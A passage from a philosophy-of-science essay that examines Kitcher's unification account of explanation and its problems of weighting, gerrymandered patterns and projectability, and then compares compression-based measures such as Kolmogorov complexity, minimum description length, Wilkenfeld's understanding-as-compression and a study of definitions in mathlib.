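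C leaves the two sets unranked, which is different from ranking them as tied. A small improvement to one of two tied sets would put it ahead, but here one could make the special patterns even stricter, or use only two of them, and C would still not rank the sets. Mathematicians call an ordering that ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked a partial order. In general, no single number attached to each set can represent such an ordering faithfully.

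Completeness does not exclude the special patterns, because every acceptable derivation that fits the flower pattern is already in the systematization. The selectiveness is now in the filling instructions rather than in how anyone uses the pattern. Kitcher's ban on artificial patterns does not exclude the flower pattern either, because flower colour is an ordinary biological category.

A formula would decide between the general pattern and the three special patterns, but the result would depend on the formula chosen. For instance, one could define a pattern's stringency as 1 divided by the number of trait pairs it permits, which gives ⅓ for the general pattern and 1 for each special pattern. If the score is the number of results times the average stringency, divided by the number of patterns, the general pattern scores 12 × ⅓ ÷ 1 = 4 and the special patterns also score 12 × 1 ÷ 3 = 4. If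 the stringencies are added instead of averaged, the special patterns score higher, with 12 × 3 ÷ 3 = 12 against 4. If they are averaged but the divisor is the square of the number of patterns, the special patterns score lower, with 12 × 1 ÷ 9, or about 1.3, against 4.

Kitcher's account of the three factors doesn't favour any of these formulas over the others. Someone could choose the weights by asking scientists which systematization they find more illuminating, but the score would then depend on those scientists' psychology. Measuring everything in bits would put the factors on a common scale, but it would require choosing a language in which to write the patterns.

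Principle O was meant to resolve such conflicts by guaranteeing a further set of patterns that combines the merits of both rivals. Kitcher gave the principle its name because he did not know whether it, or some useful restriction of it, was true. If T and R determine which patterns are more stringent, the pea crosses are a counterexample. A set that did at least as well as both rivals could contain only one pattern, because the general set contains only one. That pattern would have to be at least as stringent as one of the special patterns, say the flower pattern. It would then permit only flower colours, and could yield at most four of the twelve results.

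A restricted version of O might still hold for the corpora that scientists have actually had. But the counterexample requires only a general pattern with special cases that divide its conclusions between them.

### How often the weights matter

Some comparisons need no weights. Adding the flower pattern to the general pattern yields the same twelve results with one more pattern, so C ranks the enlarged set below the general pattern alone. C therefore eliminates redundant patterns.

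C does not settle whether new results justify adding a pattern. The flower and seed patterns together yield eight results, and adding the height pattern yields four more, but C does not rank the larger set above the smaller one. It also does not rank the general pattern, which yields twelve results, above the flower pattern alone, which yields four. Under T, a pattern is more stringent if it allows fewer fillings, and fewer fillings cannot yield more results. So C can never rank a pattern above a restricted version of it.

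Kitcher did not think this would matter much in practice. He conceded that for some possible corpora there may be no fact about which systematization is best. But he argued that scientists choose between a few definite proposals, and that his principles, though incomplete, are enough to judge the proposals they have actually faced. In the standard problem cases, such as the tower and the salt, he argued that admitting the bad derivation either adds a pattern or loses some conclusions, and C can be used to detect either change. The pea crosses would not have troubled him either. Both sets of patterns produce the same twelve derivations, so the same derivations count as explanations whichever set is the basis.

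This is a good defence if the aim is to decide which derivations explain. It does not help measure *how* unified a body of results is, because that depends on the basis, and in the pea example the principles do not determine a basis.

The history of physics gives Kitcher a better case. Before Maxwell, physicists had separate patterns for optics, diffraction and electrostatics. Maxwell's theory provided more general patterns, and physicists could recover the old ones by partly filling in the new ones in different ways. To count this as progress, Kitcher added a rule for changes of theory. A change is a gain if everything explained before still has an explanation, one new pattern absorbs at least two old ones, and the remaining patterns carry over. He expected many other episodes to require subtler comparisons of stringency.

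For a fixed corpus, the absorption rule would give the natural answer about the peas, because the three special patterns are partly filled-in versions of the general one. But the rule could not replace stringency altogether, because the loosest pattern, "some premises, therefore some conclusion", absorbs every other. There has to be a limit on how loose a pattern can be, and setting that limit is the weighting problem again.

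Morgan's pattern is a harder case for the defence. A restricted version of it could permit only the value 0.5 for the probability that two alleles are inherited together, so that it covers only genes that are inherited independently. By T this version is more stringent, but Morgan's own version explains more, so C does not rank them. Yet any geneticist would readily prefer Morgan's. Kitcher could reply that no geneticist proposed stopping at 0.5 once the linked cases were known, and that his principles only have to judge real proposals. But then the measure relies partly on scientists to discard pointless restrictions before any comparison begins. A program that searched for the best set of patterns would generate thousands of restricted versions and would need a rule for rejecting them.

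Other versions of the unification theory have the same gap. As Gijsbers describes it, Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert's theory divides a body of knowledge into basic statements and statements derived from them. Deriving an observation from the basic statements increases unification, while adding a hypothesis to them reduces it, and more complex hypotheses reduce it more. A hypothesis that accounts for only one observation reduces unification overall. The theory therefore rules out inventing a new theory for every fact, which C cannot do. But Schurz and Lambert do not assign exact values to these changes either, so their criteria also give only a partial order.

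In 2013 Kitcher listed questions that his account had left open, including how to define stringency, how to count the things explained, and whether a slightly larger set of stringent patterns is better than a smaller set of looser ones. He remarked that someone could spend a career on them and that he was glad he hadn't. By then he had given up on a single general account of explanation. He still thought unification was a real explanatory virtue and a plausible account of explanation in high-level theory and parts of mathematics.

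One of the questions on Kitcher's list is whether it would be better to explain a more diverse collection of facts even if the total were smaller. The 1989 principles leave out diversity. Twelve pea crosses count as much in the original measure as twelve results from twelve different fields, although Friedman was impressed that mechanics covered both gases and planets.

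## Deciding when two derivations share one pattern

Kitcher's score depends on counting patterns, which requires a rule for deciding when two derivations share the same one. Any two derivations share some pattern if it is loose enough, so someone who wants a high score can get it by defining patterns loosely.

### Two patterns disguised as one

Suppose scientists explain a fact with a derivation *d*, which fits pattern *P*. A rival wants to replace *d* with a different derivation, *d*′, and keep all the scientists' other explanations. Kitcher would like to reply that the rival needs an extra pattern, because the other explanations still require *P* and *d*′ requires a different one. Completeness also counts against the rival, since anyone who uses *P* has to accept every acceptable derivation that fits it, including *d*.

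The rival can get around this by adding a filling instruction to *P* that forbids exactly the substitution that produces *d*. The rival can then merge the altered pattern with the one behind *d*′, adjusting the wording until a single "pattern" yields all the derivations the rival wants and no others. The rival then has as many results as the scientists and no more patterns. Kitcher admitted that this might make his principles "toothless".

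An invented example shows how little skill the trick requires. Take this schematic argument:

1. *x* is *F*.
2. Everything that is *F* is *G*.
3. Therefore, *x* is *G*.

The filling instructions permit two pairs of phrases for *F* and *G*. The first pair is "a cross between two *Rr* pea plants" and "expected to give three red-flowered plants for every white one". The second is "a stone dropped from 20 metres" and "a thing that lands after about two seconds". Formally this is one pattern, and a stringent one, because it permits so few fillings. Adding a pair for every other topic would turn all of science into one pattern with an enormous filling instruction, and a program searching for high scores would probably find this trick early.

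Kitcher calls this gerrymandering and responds by restricting the vocabulary. The schematic sentences, the filling instructions and the classification may use only predicates that are *projectable* in the language of the corpus. Anyone who offers a pattern that breaks this rule must split the pattern into elementary ones that follow the rule, and these are the patterns counted in the score. No projectable predicate covers both pea crosses and falling stones and nothing else, so the example above counts as two patterns. Kitcher's treatment of both the tower and the salt relies on this restriction.

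### Why "green" and not "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the problem of projectability in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Some predicates support generalizing from observed cases to new ones and others do not, and logic alone does not separate them. Goodman's example is the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations seem to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the two generalizations disagree about emeralds not examined before that date.

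Which words look artificial depends on which words one starts with. "Grue" looks artificial because its definition joins two unrelated conditions with "or". But someone who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (the same definition with the colours exchanged) as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen".

Kitcher's more ordinary test is whether examining one kind of case can confirm a generalization that also covers another. Suppose that all *A*s are *C*s and all *B*s are *D*s, and that the two facts are unrelated. Then everything that is *A* or *B* is *C* or *D*, but nobody could confirm this generalization by examining only *A*s and finding that they are *C*s. For example, no number of pea crosses with the expected ratio would support a claim about falling stones. "*A* or *B*" therefore fails the test, and a pattern that relies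 on it is two patterns.

This test seems to draw the line in the right place, but it relies on people's judgments about what confirms what. In Goodman's solution, "green" is better *entrenched* than "grue" because people have used it, or words that apply to the same things, in many more successful generalizations. On that view, projectability depends on how a community has reasoned in the past. The score then depends on a habit that readers share, though it still does not vary with any one reader's memory or taste.

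Whether two derivations seem to share one pattern also depends on what the people comparing them believe. Mineralogists had good reason to treat jade as a single material until 1863, when the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that the name covered two minerals with different compositions, now called jadeite and nephrite. Derivations of some property of jade from its composition would have seemed to share one pattern before Damour's analysis and to follow two afterwards, although neither the stones nor the derivations had changed. Kitcher accepts this kind of dependence, since he asks whether a predicate is projectable "from the perspective of *K*".

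### Deriving each statement from itself

A pattern can use natural vocabulary and still be spurious. The single pattern "*p*, therefore *p*", where *p* may be any accepted statement, yields everything in the corpus, but it is so loose that it has little unifying power.

Gijsbers describes a way to make the pattern "*p*, therefore *p*" more stringent, which Kitcher had already noticed. It restricts *p* to the conclusions of a genuine pattern, such as Mendel's. The restricted pattern yields the same conclusions as the genuine one and permits no more fillings, because every conclusion came from at least one filling of the genuine pattern. Repeating this for every genuine pattern produces a spurious unification, in which every fact explains itself, with the same number of patterns, the same conclusions and at least as much stringency as the original set.

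Strictly speaking, Kitcher's 1989 principles do not allow the claim about stringency. His principle T compares only patterns with the same classification, and an argument that repeats its premise has a different classification from Mendel's. His principles therefore leave the two sets unranked instead of tied. This is still a problem for him, because he needs the set with Mendel's pattern to rank higher.

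In 1981 Kitcher added a requirement to exclude such cases, which Gijsbers quotes in full. A pattern's unification is spurious if the pattern could yield any sentence once its filling instructions were relaxed to let each dummy letter be replaced by other expressions of the same grammatical type. Kitcher reasoned that the non-logical words left in such a pattern are idle, and only the filling instructions make it appear to have structure. "*p*, therefore *p*" fails however tightly its instructions restrict *p*, because relaxing them would let *p* be any sentence.

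In practice the requirement excludes patterns whose conclusion is a bare dummy letter. Gijsbers argues that some of these patterns are good. Deriving *q* from "*p*" and "if *p* then *q*" can explain. If someone asks why a rose is red, it may be enough to say that John planted it and he plants only red roses. Kitcher could fairly answer this example by replacing the logical pattern with one about gardeners: *G* planted *x*, *G* plants only things with trait *T*, so *x* has *T*. This conclusion contains more than a dummy letter.

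Gijsbers also has a more general argument. If one can explain *p* and can explain *q*, one can surely explain "*p* and *q*", and the same should hold for anything else that follows from explained statements. Kitcher's theory could allow for this in three ways:

- It could add every valid form of inference as a separate pattern, but there are infinitely many, so no set of patterns would unify anything.
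- It could add one general pattern, "these explained statements, therefore whatever follows from them", but the 1981 requirement excludes it.
- It could let logical patterns in without counting them, but then "*p*, therefore *p*" would be free as well, and a set made only of self-derivations would score best.

Kitcher could reject the assumption behind this argument. The explanations of *p* and of *q* together fully explain why "*p* and *q*" holds, so the conjunction need not count as a further result in the score. It might even be better not to count it, since otherwise anyone could increase the number of results by joining old ones with "and".

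The requirement also lets bad patterns through, and Kitcher has no comparable answer to this problem. Gijsbers's example is "*a* is bigger than the moon, therefore *a* is bigger than the moon", where *a* may be any object for which a legitimate pattern yields that conclusion. This pattern passes because, however far one relaxes the instructions, it yields only sentences about things being bigger than the moon.

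We can write a similar pattern for the pea crosses: "The expected distribution of traits for cross *c* is *E*; therefore, the expected distribution of traits for cross *c* is *E*." Since *K* contains everything that follows from its members, it already contains all twelve premises. This one pattern yields all twelve results using only the ordinary vocabulary of genetics. It satisfies both the ban on gerrymandering and the 1981 requirement, but nobody would learn anything about heredity from reading the twelve derivations.

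Forbidding the use of a conclusion as its own premise would not solve the problem. One could derive each distribution from a premise that joins it to an irrelevant fact, then vary that fact to escape the next rule. The difficulty is that Kitcher's score increases with the number of results and decreases with the number of patterns, but a derivation may use any number of accepted premises without lowering the score.

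Schurz (2014), in *Unification and Explanation*, criticizes Kitcher's reliance on stringency with another example. Kitcher dismissed the derivation of everything from God's will as too loose, but Schurz points out that adding the premise that God has white hair makes the pattern stricter and no better. He also doubts that looseness is what makes the pattern bad, since a complete physical theory might derive every physical fact by one very general pattern, and nobody would want to exclude such a theory.

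### Charging for premises

Schurz and Lambert's theory avoids spurious unification by counting assumed basic hypotheses against it. Gijsbers (2014), in *Unification as a Measure of Natural Classification*, reduces their scoring to four rules, where *g* is the gain from deriving an observation and *h* is the loss from assuming a basic hypothesis.

| | Basic | Derived |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 0 | +*g* |
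| Hypothesis | −*h* | 0 |

A hypothesis derived from more basic ones adds no new assumptions. Once physicists have assumed Newton's laws, for example, they don't need to assume Kepler's laws separately.

Gijsbers gives the example of *n* lumps of metal, each observed to be yellow, to be fairly soft and to melt at 1,337 kelvin. This gives 3*n* basic observations and a score of 0. We then add a hypothesis for each lump, that it is gold, and three general hypotheses: all gold is yellow, all gold is fairly soft, and all gold melts at 1,337 kelvin. All 3*n* observations follow from these *n* + 3 hypotheses, so the score becomes 3*ng* − (*n* + 3)*h*.

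Whether this is an improvement depends on the weights. If each hypothesis subtracts twice as much as an observation adds, the score is (*n* − 6)*g*. Calling the lumps gold then reduces unification if there are fewer than six lumps, makes no difference if there are six, and increases it if there are more. If each hypothesis subtracts three times as much, the score is −9*g* however many lumps there are. In the full theory, "this lump is gold" should subtract less than a general law because it is less complex, but without exact values the problem of weighting remains.

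Deriving an observation from itself gains nothing, whatever the weights. The observation must already be a basic statement, and it remains one afterward. The twelve circular derivations about peas therefore score 0.

Explanations by God's will do worse. Explaining *n* facts this way requires the law that whatever God wants happens, plus *n* new hypotheses, each stating that God wanted one of the facts. Schurz holds that each hypothesis reduces unification by more than the fact it explains increases it, so unification decreases overall, and the white hair reduces it further. This is a better reason to reject the pattern than its looseness. A complete physics would derive an enormous number of facts from a few laws and an initial state, without a new assumption for each fact.

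The same rule is hard for honest science to meet. Geneticists around 1900 could not observe alleles, so saying that a plant was *Rr* was a hypothesis. If that hypothesis accounted for only one cross, it would add more to our assumptions than to our explanations, just like a hypothesis about what God wanted. It becomes worthwhile when the same plant appears in several crosses. This seems right, because repeated crosses distinguish a useful hypothesis about hidden alleles from an idle one.

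Two features of the accounting still depend on people. The first is the division between observations and hypotheses. Gijsbers leaves open how to draw it, but suggests that the data could be the statements a scientific community accepts as beyond rational discussion. On that reading, a community can change its score by no longer arguing about a statement. In mathematics, which has no observations in the ordinary sense, someone would have to choose which theorems count as data.

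Schurz and Lambert also give full credit only to derivations that are deductive and cite causes. This matters mainly for backward derivations, such as deriving a tower's height from the length of its shadow.

### How much rewording the accounts can stand

Schurz and Lambert define what counts as one statement better than Friedman does. Before counting, they break every statement into its smallest relevant parts. "*p* and not *q*" becomes two statements, "*p*" and "not *q*". The pair "*p* or *q*" and "*p* or not *q*" becomes the single statement "*p*", because the two together are equivalent to it. Schurz reports that logically equivalent sets of statements always have the same parts. Joining laws with "and" or rewriting them in a longer equivalent form therefore does not change the score.

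This is progress towards independence of language, but it covers only rewording within a fixed vocabulary. Suppose a lamp is lit if and only if its switch is on. In ordinary vocabulary this splits into two parts: if the switch is on the lamp is lit, and if the lamp is lit the switch is on. Now suppose another language has a basic word, "matched", for a lamp and switch that are either both on or both off. In that language the same fact is the single statement that they are matched, so it has one part instead of two and would presumably carry a smaller penalty.

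Someone could take this further by defining "lawful" as "obeying every law of physics". "Everything is lawful" would then state all of physics in one short hypothesis. If the definition of "lawful" doesn't count as an assumption, neither do the laws it contains. Schurz and Lambert would have to count the definition or forbid the word, and either way they need a standard for acceptable vocabulary. Their accounting removes spurious unification, but it still needs something like projectability. Measures in bits require a similar choice of programming language.

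### When scientists change the vocabulary

Kitcher could not limit scientists to the vocabulary of some date, because some of the best unifications depended on new concepts. But if scientists may change their language to increase unification, a rival can propose a language in which "pea cross or falling stone" is a projectable predicate. Kitcher therefore added that a gain in unification justifies a change of language or belief only if the old language and beliefs provide no strong arguments against the change.

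Maxwell's theory met this condition. Physicists had treated light separately from electricity and magnetism only because they saw nothing in common between them. Maxwell joined them under the predicate "transverse wave propagated with velocity *c*", which physicists could already recognize as projectable. A rival who joins peas and stones, by contrast, faces a definite argument from past practice, since observing peas has never confirmed anything about stones. To answer it, the rival would have to change what counts as evidence for what, and Kitcher expects this to require changes throughout the corpus that established arguments would rule out.

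The history of science shows that applying this proviso depends heavily on the beliefs of the time. Darwin offered a large gain in unification and also answered the main objections, such as the gaps in the fossil record and the apparent uselessness of half-formed organs. In the 1920s and 1930s, Alfred Wegener's supporters could show that moving continents would unify many facts about geology, past climate and the distribution of species. But geologists believed they had a conclusive argument that continents could not move, so they saw the theory as an attractive fantasy, and further examples of what it unified did not persuade them.

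Geologists changed their minds about continental drift in the 1960s. Wegener's derivations had already promised much the same unity, but geologists had changed which premises they would accept. In 1930, a score computed over the accepted corpus would have given his theory no credit, although the theory was closer to the truth than its rivals. The proviso doesn't supply a formula for such cases either. Kitcher remarks in a note that scientists sometimes differ in how they weigh the advantages of unifying against the arguments for leaving things alone, and he thinks this diversity is good for science.

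### Explanation in the limit of inquiry

If acceptable explanations vary with the corpus, Kitcher needs a separate account of which explanations are *correct*. He rejects the obvious proposal, applying his measure to the set of all true statements, for two reasons. The statements would have to be in some particular language, and different languages might have different projectable predicates. The set would also already contain every truth about what explains what, so unification would not be needed to determine those truths.

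He turns instead to the future of science, which he imagines as a sequence of practices that continues indefinitely and changes only in rational ways. Each practice has a language, a body of beliefs and an explanatory store. The search for unification, with its proviso, is among the principles that govern the changes. A predicate is *correctly* projectable if scientists count it as projectable in the limit of this sequence. True statements are those in the body of beliefs in the limit, and correct explanations are the derivations in the explanatory store in the limit.

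This looks circular, because projectability helps determine which changes are rational, and rational change then defines projectability. Kitcher replies that these are two different notions of projectability. What scientists *accept* as projectable at a given time guides their next step, and *correct* projectability is what they arrive at if they keep taking such steps. The reply works if one can state the principles of rational change without mentioning truth or correctness. Kitcher thought this possible but conceded that much of the work remained.

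David Lewis raised the main objection to this approach when he asked what happens if the world isn't unified. If many unrelated factors cause things to happen, the best unification of everything people know might replace some of those factors with a tidier story. Kitcher calls the person who would do this the "obsessive unifier". Kitcher wants to keep the principle that whatever is causally relevant to an event is also explanatorily relevant to it, so he cannot accept that the best unification might omit a real cause.

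Kitcher holds that explanation consists in unification, so he cannot simply reply that the world happens to be unified, which would make unification only a useful guide to explanation. Kitcher (1994), in *The unity of science and the unity of nature*, names Copernicus, Lavoisier, Maxwell and Darwin among those who demanded unity, and asks why anyone without faith in a wise creator should take the demand seriously. His 1989 answer, which takes a hint from Immanuel Kant and the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, is that no causal truths are independent of the search for order. On this view, being a basic cause consists in figuring in the best systematization in the limit, so the best unification cannot leave out a real cause.

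This does not guarantee that the world will turn out to be unified. Inquiry might end with a handful of patterns in one possible world and a huge number in another, even if scientists in both had looked equally hard for unity. The final score could therefore still depend on what the world is like. But people who think that causes were at work long before anyone looked for order will find this view very hard to accept. Lewis's objection depends on their assumption that causes are independent of inquiry. Kitcher's main argument against that assumption is that nobody can explain how people would come to know about such causes.

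### Roland's God problem

Even someone who accepts Kitcher's view of causes may doubt that the search for unification leads to a single limit. Roland (2008), in *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier*, argues that every scientific practice has an absurd rival that unifies at least as well. He starts with a pattern in which two groups of organisms descend from the same ancestors, the ancestors had a certain trait, the trait was heritable, and nothing intervened to change it, so members of both groups have the trait. The conclusion still follows when Roland puts "God willed that" in front of each premise and adds the premise that whatever God wills is the case.

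One can do this to every pattern in science. The new set has the same number of patterns and the same conclusions, and every filling of an old pattern gives a filling of the new one, so neither set is more stringent. The new patterns also resemble each other more, since all of them refer to God's will. Kitcher wrote in 1981 that patterns unify better if they share a common core. Roland sees no good reason for a shared outer shell to count for less, and on that view the absurd practice unifies better than the original.

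Roland argues that Kitcher has no independent way to show that God is idle in these derivations, which would be the natural reply to them. In replying to an earlier critic, Kitcher had identified the working parts of a theory as whatever its successful explanatory patterns mention, and the new patterns mention God in every premise. Using the ordinary patterns to judge God idle assumes that they are the right ones. An appeal to simplicity has the same weakness if, as Roland suggests, Kitcher's measure was meant to define simplicity.

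The problem is less serious than it looks for a score over a fixed corpus. Roland requires only that the conclusion of an explanation belong to the corpus. Kitcher's 1989 definition requires this of the premises too, so people who do not already accept that God willed each of these things cannot use the new patterns. Each new pattern also needs one more premise than the original. Schurz and Lambert's accounting would penalize the new practice further for replacing observed facts with hypotheses about God's will. Roland's tie arises because Kitcher does not lower the score for extra premises, and counting them breaks the tie without any appeal to causes.

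The problem is harder to dismiss for the limit of inquiry. One community might begin with the ordinary patterns, and another with their religious counterparts, whose premises it believes. If the two sets unify equally well, neither community gains by switching, and each may keep its own set forever. Kitcher's principles of rational change might include something that would bring them together, but he had not stated it. If the communities can end with different patterns because they began with different ones, "the limit" does not pick out one set of correct explanations.

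A score computed today can therefore have only the first of the three kinds of independence in full. Once somebody has fixed the corpus, the permitted vocabulary and the weights, the score does not depend on any particular reader's memory, training or taste. It still depends on what the community believes and on the community's language, except for the logical rewording that Schurz and Lambert can handle. Both dependences might disappear at the limit of inquiry, if that limit exists and is unique, but nobody can compute a score there.

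### Could nature fix the language?

A realist might instead answer that whether a predicate is projectable depends on whether it names a *natural kind*, a group that exists in nature however people classify things, such as gold or electrons. Roland recommends adding this sort of realism to Kitcher's theory. On his view, causes are part of the world's structure whether or not anyone unifies anything, and scientists' generalizations about kinds succeed because the kinds match that structure. Scientists could then call God idle on causal grounds, and "green" would be a better word than "grue" regardless of anyone's habits.

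Kitcher called this option strong realism and thought it could not explain how people could learn which predicates name kinds. Roland answers that they can learn this from which generalizations succeed. That is plausible, but scientists can only test generalizations they can state, and they choose which to test in the language they already have. The jade example fits realism well, since the difference Damour discovered was there all along. But it also shows that before 1863, a careful person computing the score would have had the wrong vocabulary and no way of knowing it.

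Roland also concedes, in a note, that realism does not guarantee a unique map of the world's causal order. If several equally good maps use different kinds, nature narrows the choice of language but does not settle it.

Gijsbers would reverse the order and use unification to measure how natural a classification is. He takes the idea from the physicist Pierre Duhem, who called a classification natural if its groupings correspond to real relations in nature. Duhem thought scientists could recognize such a classification by its success, especially in prediction, without knowing what the real relations were. Gijsbers wants something people can measure, and proposes Schurz and Lambert's accounting. But if we measure naturalness by unification, we cannot also use naturalness to decide which vocabulary the measure may use.

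Causal realism helps even less in mathematics. Numbers and groups do not cause anything, so causal structure cannot separate a good definition from a gerrymandered one. Mathematicians generally keep a definition if it helps them prove many different things. This is already a judgement about unification, and they make it in the language they have.

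## Measuring description length instead of counting patterns

Kitcher's three factors are hard to combine because they have no common unit. The obvious fix is to write the patterns and their fillings in a binary code and count the bits. It takes bits to state each pattern and to specify which filling yields each fact. The shorter the whole description of the corpus, the more unified the corpus is. Kitcher remarked in a note to his 1989 paper that his idea might be better expressed using work in artificial intelligence than using logic, and most of the programs that compute something like this score come from computer science.

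### The shortest possible description

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and then stops. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a low complexity, because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them can be much shorter than one that lists them in full. A corpus of statements is also a string of symbols, so it has a Kolmogorov complexity.

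This number depends on the programming language, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages *A* and *B* there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

|*K*_A(*x*) − *K*_B(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

The proof uses an interpreter for *B* written in *A*. Putting this interpreter in front of any *B* program gives an *A* program with the same output. The shortest *A* program for *x* is therefore at most as long as the shortest *B* program for *x* plus the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and neither interpreter depends on *x*.

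For a large enough corpus, then, the choice of language makes little proportional difference. But the theorem sets no limit on *c* that holds for all pairs of languages. Just as one could define "lawful" as "obeying every law of physics", one could design a language in which a single short command prints all of present-day physics. Its constant relative to an ordinary language would be roughly the length of that physics as described in the ordinary language.

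No program can compute *K*(*x*) for every *x*. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is over a billion bits. The second program would need only the first program, a loop and the number one billion, so it would presumably be far shorter than a billion bits. (If it isn't, a larger number will do, because writing a larger number takes very few extra bits.) But by definition, no program that short can print that string. A computer can still find upper limits on *K*(*x*) by finding shorter and shorter programs that print *x*. In general it cannot confirm that it has found the shortest, because some shorter program may still be running and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever stop.

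In practice, people use *minimum description length*. They fix a code and a limited range of hypotheses, and look for the hypothesis *H* that minimizes

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*),

where *L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and *L*(*D* | *H*) is the number needed to state the data *D* with its help. A vague hypothesis is cheap to state but leaves most of the data to be spelled out. An elaborate one may cost more bits than it saves.

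### A thousand facts

In an invented example, a corpus contains 1,000 facts, each of which takes 50 bits to write out. One general pattern covers them all and takes 400 bits to state, plus 12 bits per fact to fill in the pattern. Five narrower patterns could cover the same facts instead. They take 1,500 bits in total to state, plus 10 bits per fact to select a pattern and fill it in.

| | Plain list | One pattern | Five patterns |
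|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the patterns | 0 | 400 | 1,500 |
| Stating the facts | 50,000 | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Total bits | 50,000 | 12,400 | 11,500 |

One pattern is better than five if we only count patterns, but the five give the shorter description. We don't have to choose a weight for stringency, because a stricter pattern leaves fewer possible fillings and so needs fewer bits to specify each one. The five patterns take 1,100 more bits to state but save 2 bits per fact, so they shorten the description only if the corpus contains more than 550 facts.

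The description that uses the five patterns is shorter by 900 bits. If a change of language made the patterns more than 900 bits longer and changed nothing else, the order would reverse. An interpreter can easily take more than 900 bits, so the invariance theorem doesn't rule out a reversal when the margin is this small. With 100,000 facts of the same kind, the margin would be 198,900 bits, and it would take a much stranger language to reverse the order.

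Description length also ranks the general pattern against the three special ones for the twelve pea crosses, which Kitcher's principles did not do. Identifying a result requires specifying one of three pairs of traits (about 1.6 bits) and one of four crosses (2 bits). Identifying all twelve takes about 43 bits with either the general pattern or the special ones, because choosing a special pattern takes as many bits as choosing a pair of traits. But the same lines appear in all three special patterns, so the general pattern gives a shorter total description, as a geneticist would expect.

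Several spurious unifications fail because they don't shorten the description. A single pattern covering peas and falling stones still needs filling instructions that spell out both. In "*p*, therefore *p*", the filling is the whole statement. These results assume a projectable vocabulary, but measuring description length shows how many bits an unnatural vocabulary would have to save to change them.

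### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, argued that to understand something is to have a compressed representation of it and be able to unpack that representation. On this view, one person understands a thing better than another in a given context to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description.

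Wilkenfeld gives the example of a fellow graduate student who, to save time in an exam, memorized a whole proof that a system of logic is sound. If he had forgotten even one trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician can produce at least as much while storing much less, by remembering the rules of the system and the general shape of the proof and working out the rest.

The most serious objection is that some ways of compressing a proof have nothing to do with understanding it. If a proof contains a run of similar symbols, a rule for that run makes the proof shorter to store but no clearer. Wilkenfeld replies that the theory is about what *people* can use to reconstruct information, and people would rarely find such a rule useful. He replies similarly to a counterexample to unification from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" from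 a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". The resulting system is more unified than the usual one, but people find it much harder to understand. Wilkenfeld says this is because most people could only memorize it by brute force.

Both replies may be right about understanding, but they rely on a reader. The definition refers to a person and to information useful in that person's context. A score that leaves these clauses out cannot rule out counting the Sheffer stroke as a gain in understanding, because the stroke shortens the list of basic symbols and axioms.

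Another objection is that people can understand a single fact without compressing anything. For example, Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter understands why he was late when he tells her that a meeting ran long. He answers that his theory only compares degrees of understanding. His wife has sat through meetings and can infer much more from the same sentence, so she understands his lateness better. This seems fair, although it doesn't explain what the daughter's understanding consists of.

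Wilkenfeld concedes more in an example about curve fitting. In it, 22 data points roughly follow a quadratic curve with some random error, but a degree-ten polynomial fits them more closely. He accepts that the degree-ten curve gives more understanding than the quadratic plus a list of exact errors if someone wants to understand only those 22 points. The quadratic is better for understanding how the points fit into the wider world, because it predicts new points more accurately. Which curve gives more understanding therefore depends on which corpus one wants to compress.

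Wilkenfeld also holds that the choice of language matters little if the language is expressive enough and the data are rich enough. That is true of a very large corpus, but the thousand facts above show that the choice can still matter for a fairly large one. He mentions as a speculative advantage that his kind of understanding could in principle be quantified. A later proposal, *Compressing Graphs*, keeps the idea of compression but represents what a person understands as a graph, so the connections between facts matter as well as the space the facts take up.

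### Mathematics as something compressible

Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of understanding in mathematics. A short program can print every theorem of a formal system by storing the axioms and searching through all possible proofs. Adding definitions and lemmas would only make the program longer. By this measure the bare axioms are about the best possible description of all the theorems, but nobody understands number theory just by knowing its axioms. Kolmogorov complexity does not count the work it takes to get from the description to the facts.

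Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, avoid this problem by allowing only one kind of compression, naming something and then using the name. Unpacking a definition is quick and needs no search. The digits of π have low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program computes them, but nobody knows how to shorten them by naming repeated strings of digits.

Their thesis is that the mathematics people discover and value is a tiny part of all valid deduction, distinguished by how well nested definitions compress it. Their simplest example is place notation, where writing "10" for ten ones and "100" for ten tens lets a few symbols stand for enormous numbers. In their mathematical model of this, a very sparse set of names lets short expressions reach exponentially far if the order of symbols doesn't matter, but a comparably sparse set gives only a constant-factor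 gain if it does.

Aksenov and colleagues tested the model on mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, which had about 464,000 entries in the version they used. They compared three quantities for each entry:

- its *wrapped length*, the number of tokens in its definition or proof as written;
- its *unwrapped length*, the number of primitive symbols left after replacing every name with what it stands for, all the way down;
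- its *depth*, the number of layers of names to unpack.

The median wrapped length stayed between about 50 and 120 tokens at nearly every depth up to 300. The unwrapped length roughly doubled with each layer, reaching about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols for the longest entry, a theorem in algebraic geometry. These results fit the model in which order doesn't matter.

The figures show how much mathematicians gain from definitions, but they are weaker evidence that mathematics is intelligible because it can be compressed. If each entry uses two entries from the layer below, the unwrapped length doubles with every layer, whatever the subject. A library of pointless theorems built this way would show the same growth. Testing the thesis would require a comparable library of mathematics that people do *not* value. The paper offers a theoretical argument instead. Proofs that a typical long logical formula has no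 solution probably require checking nearly every case, so no definitions could shorten them much, and mathematicians don't care about such theorems individually.

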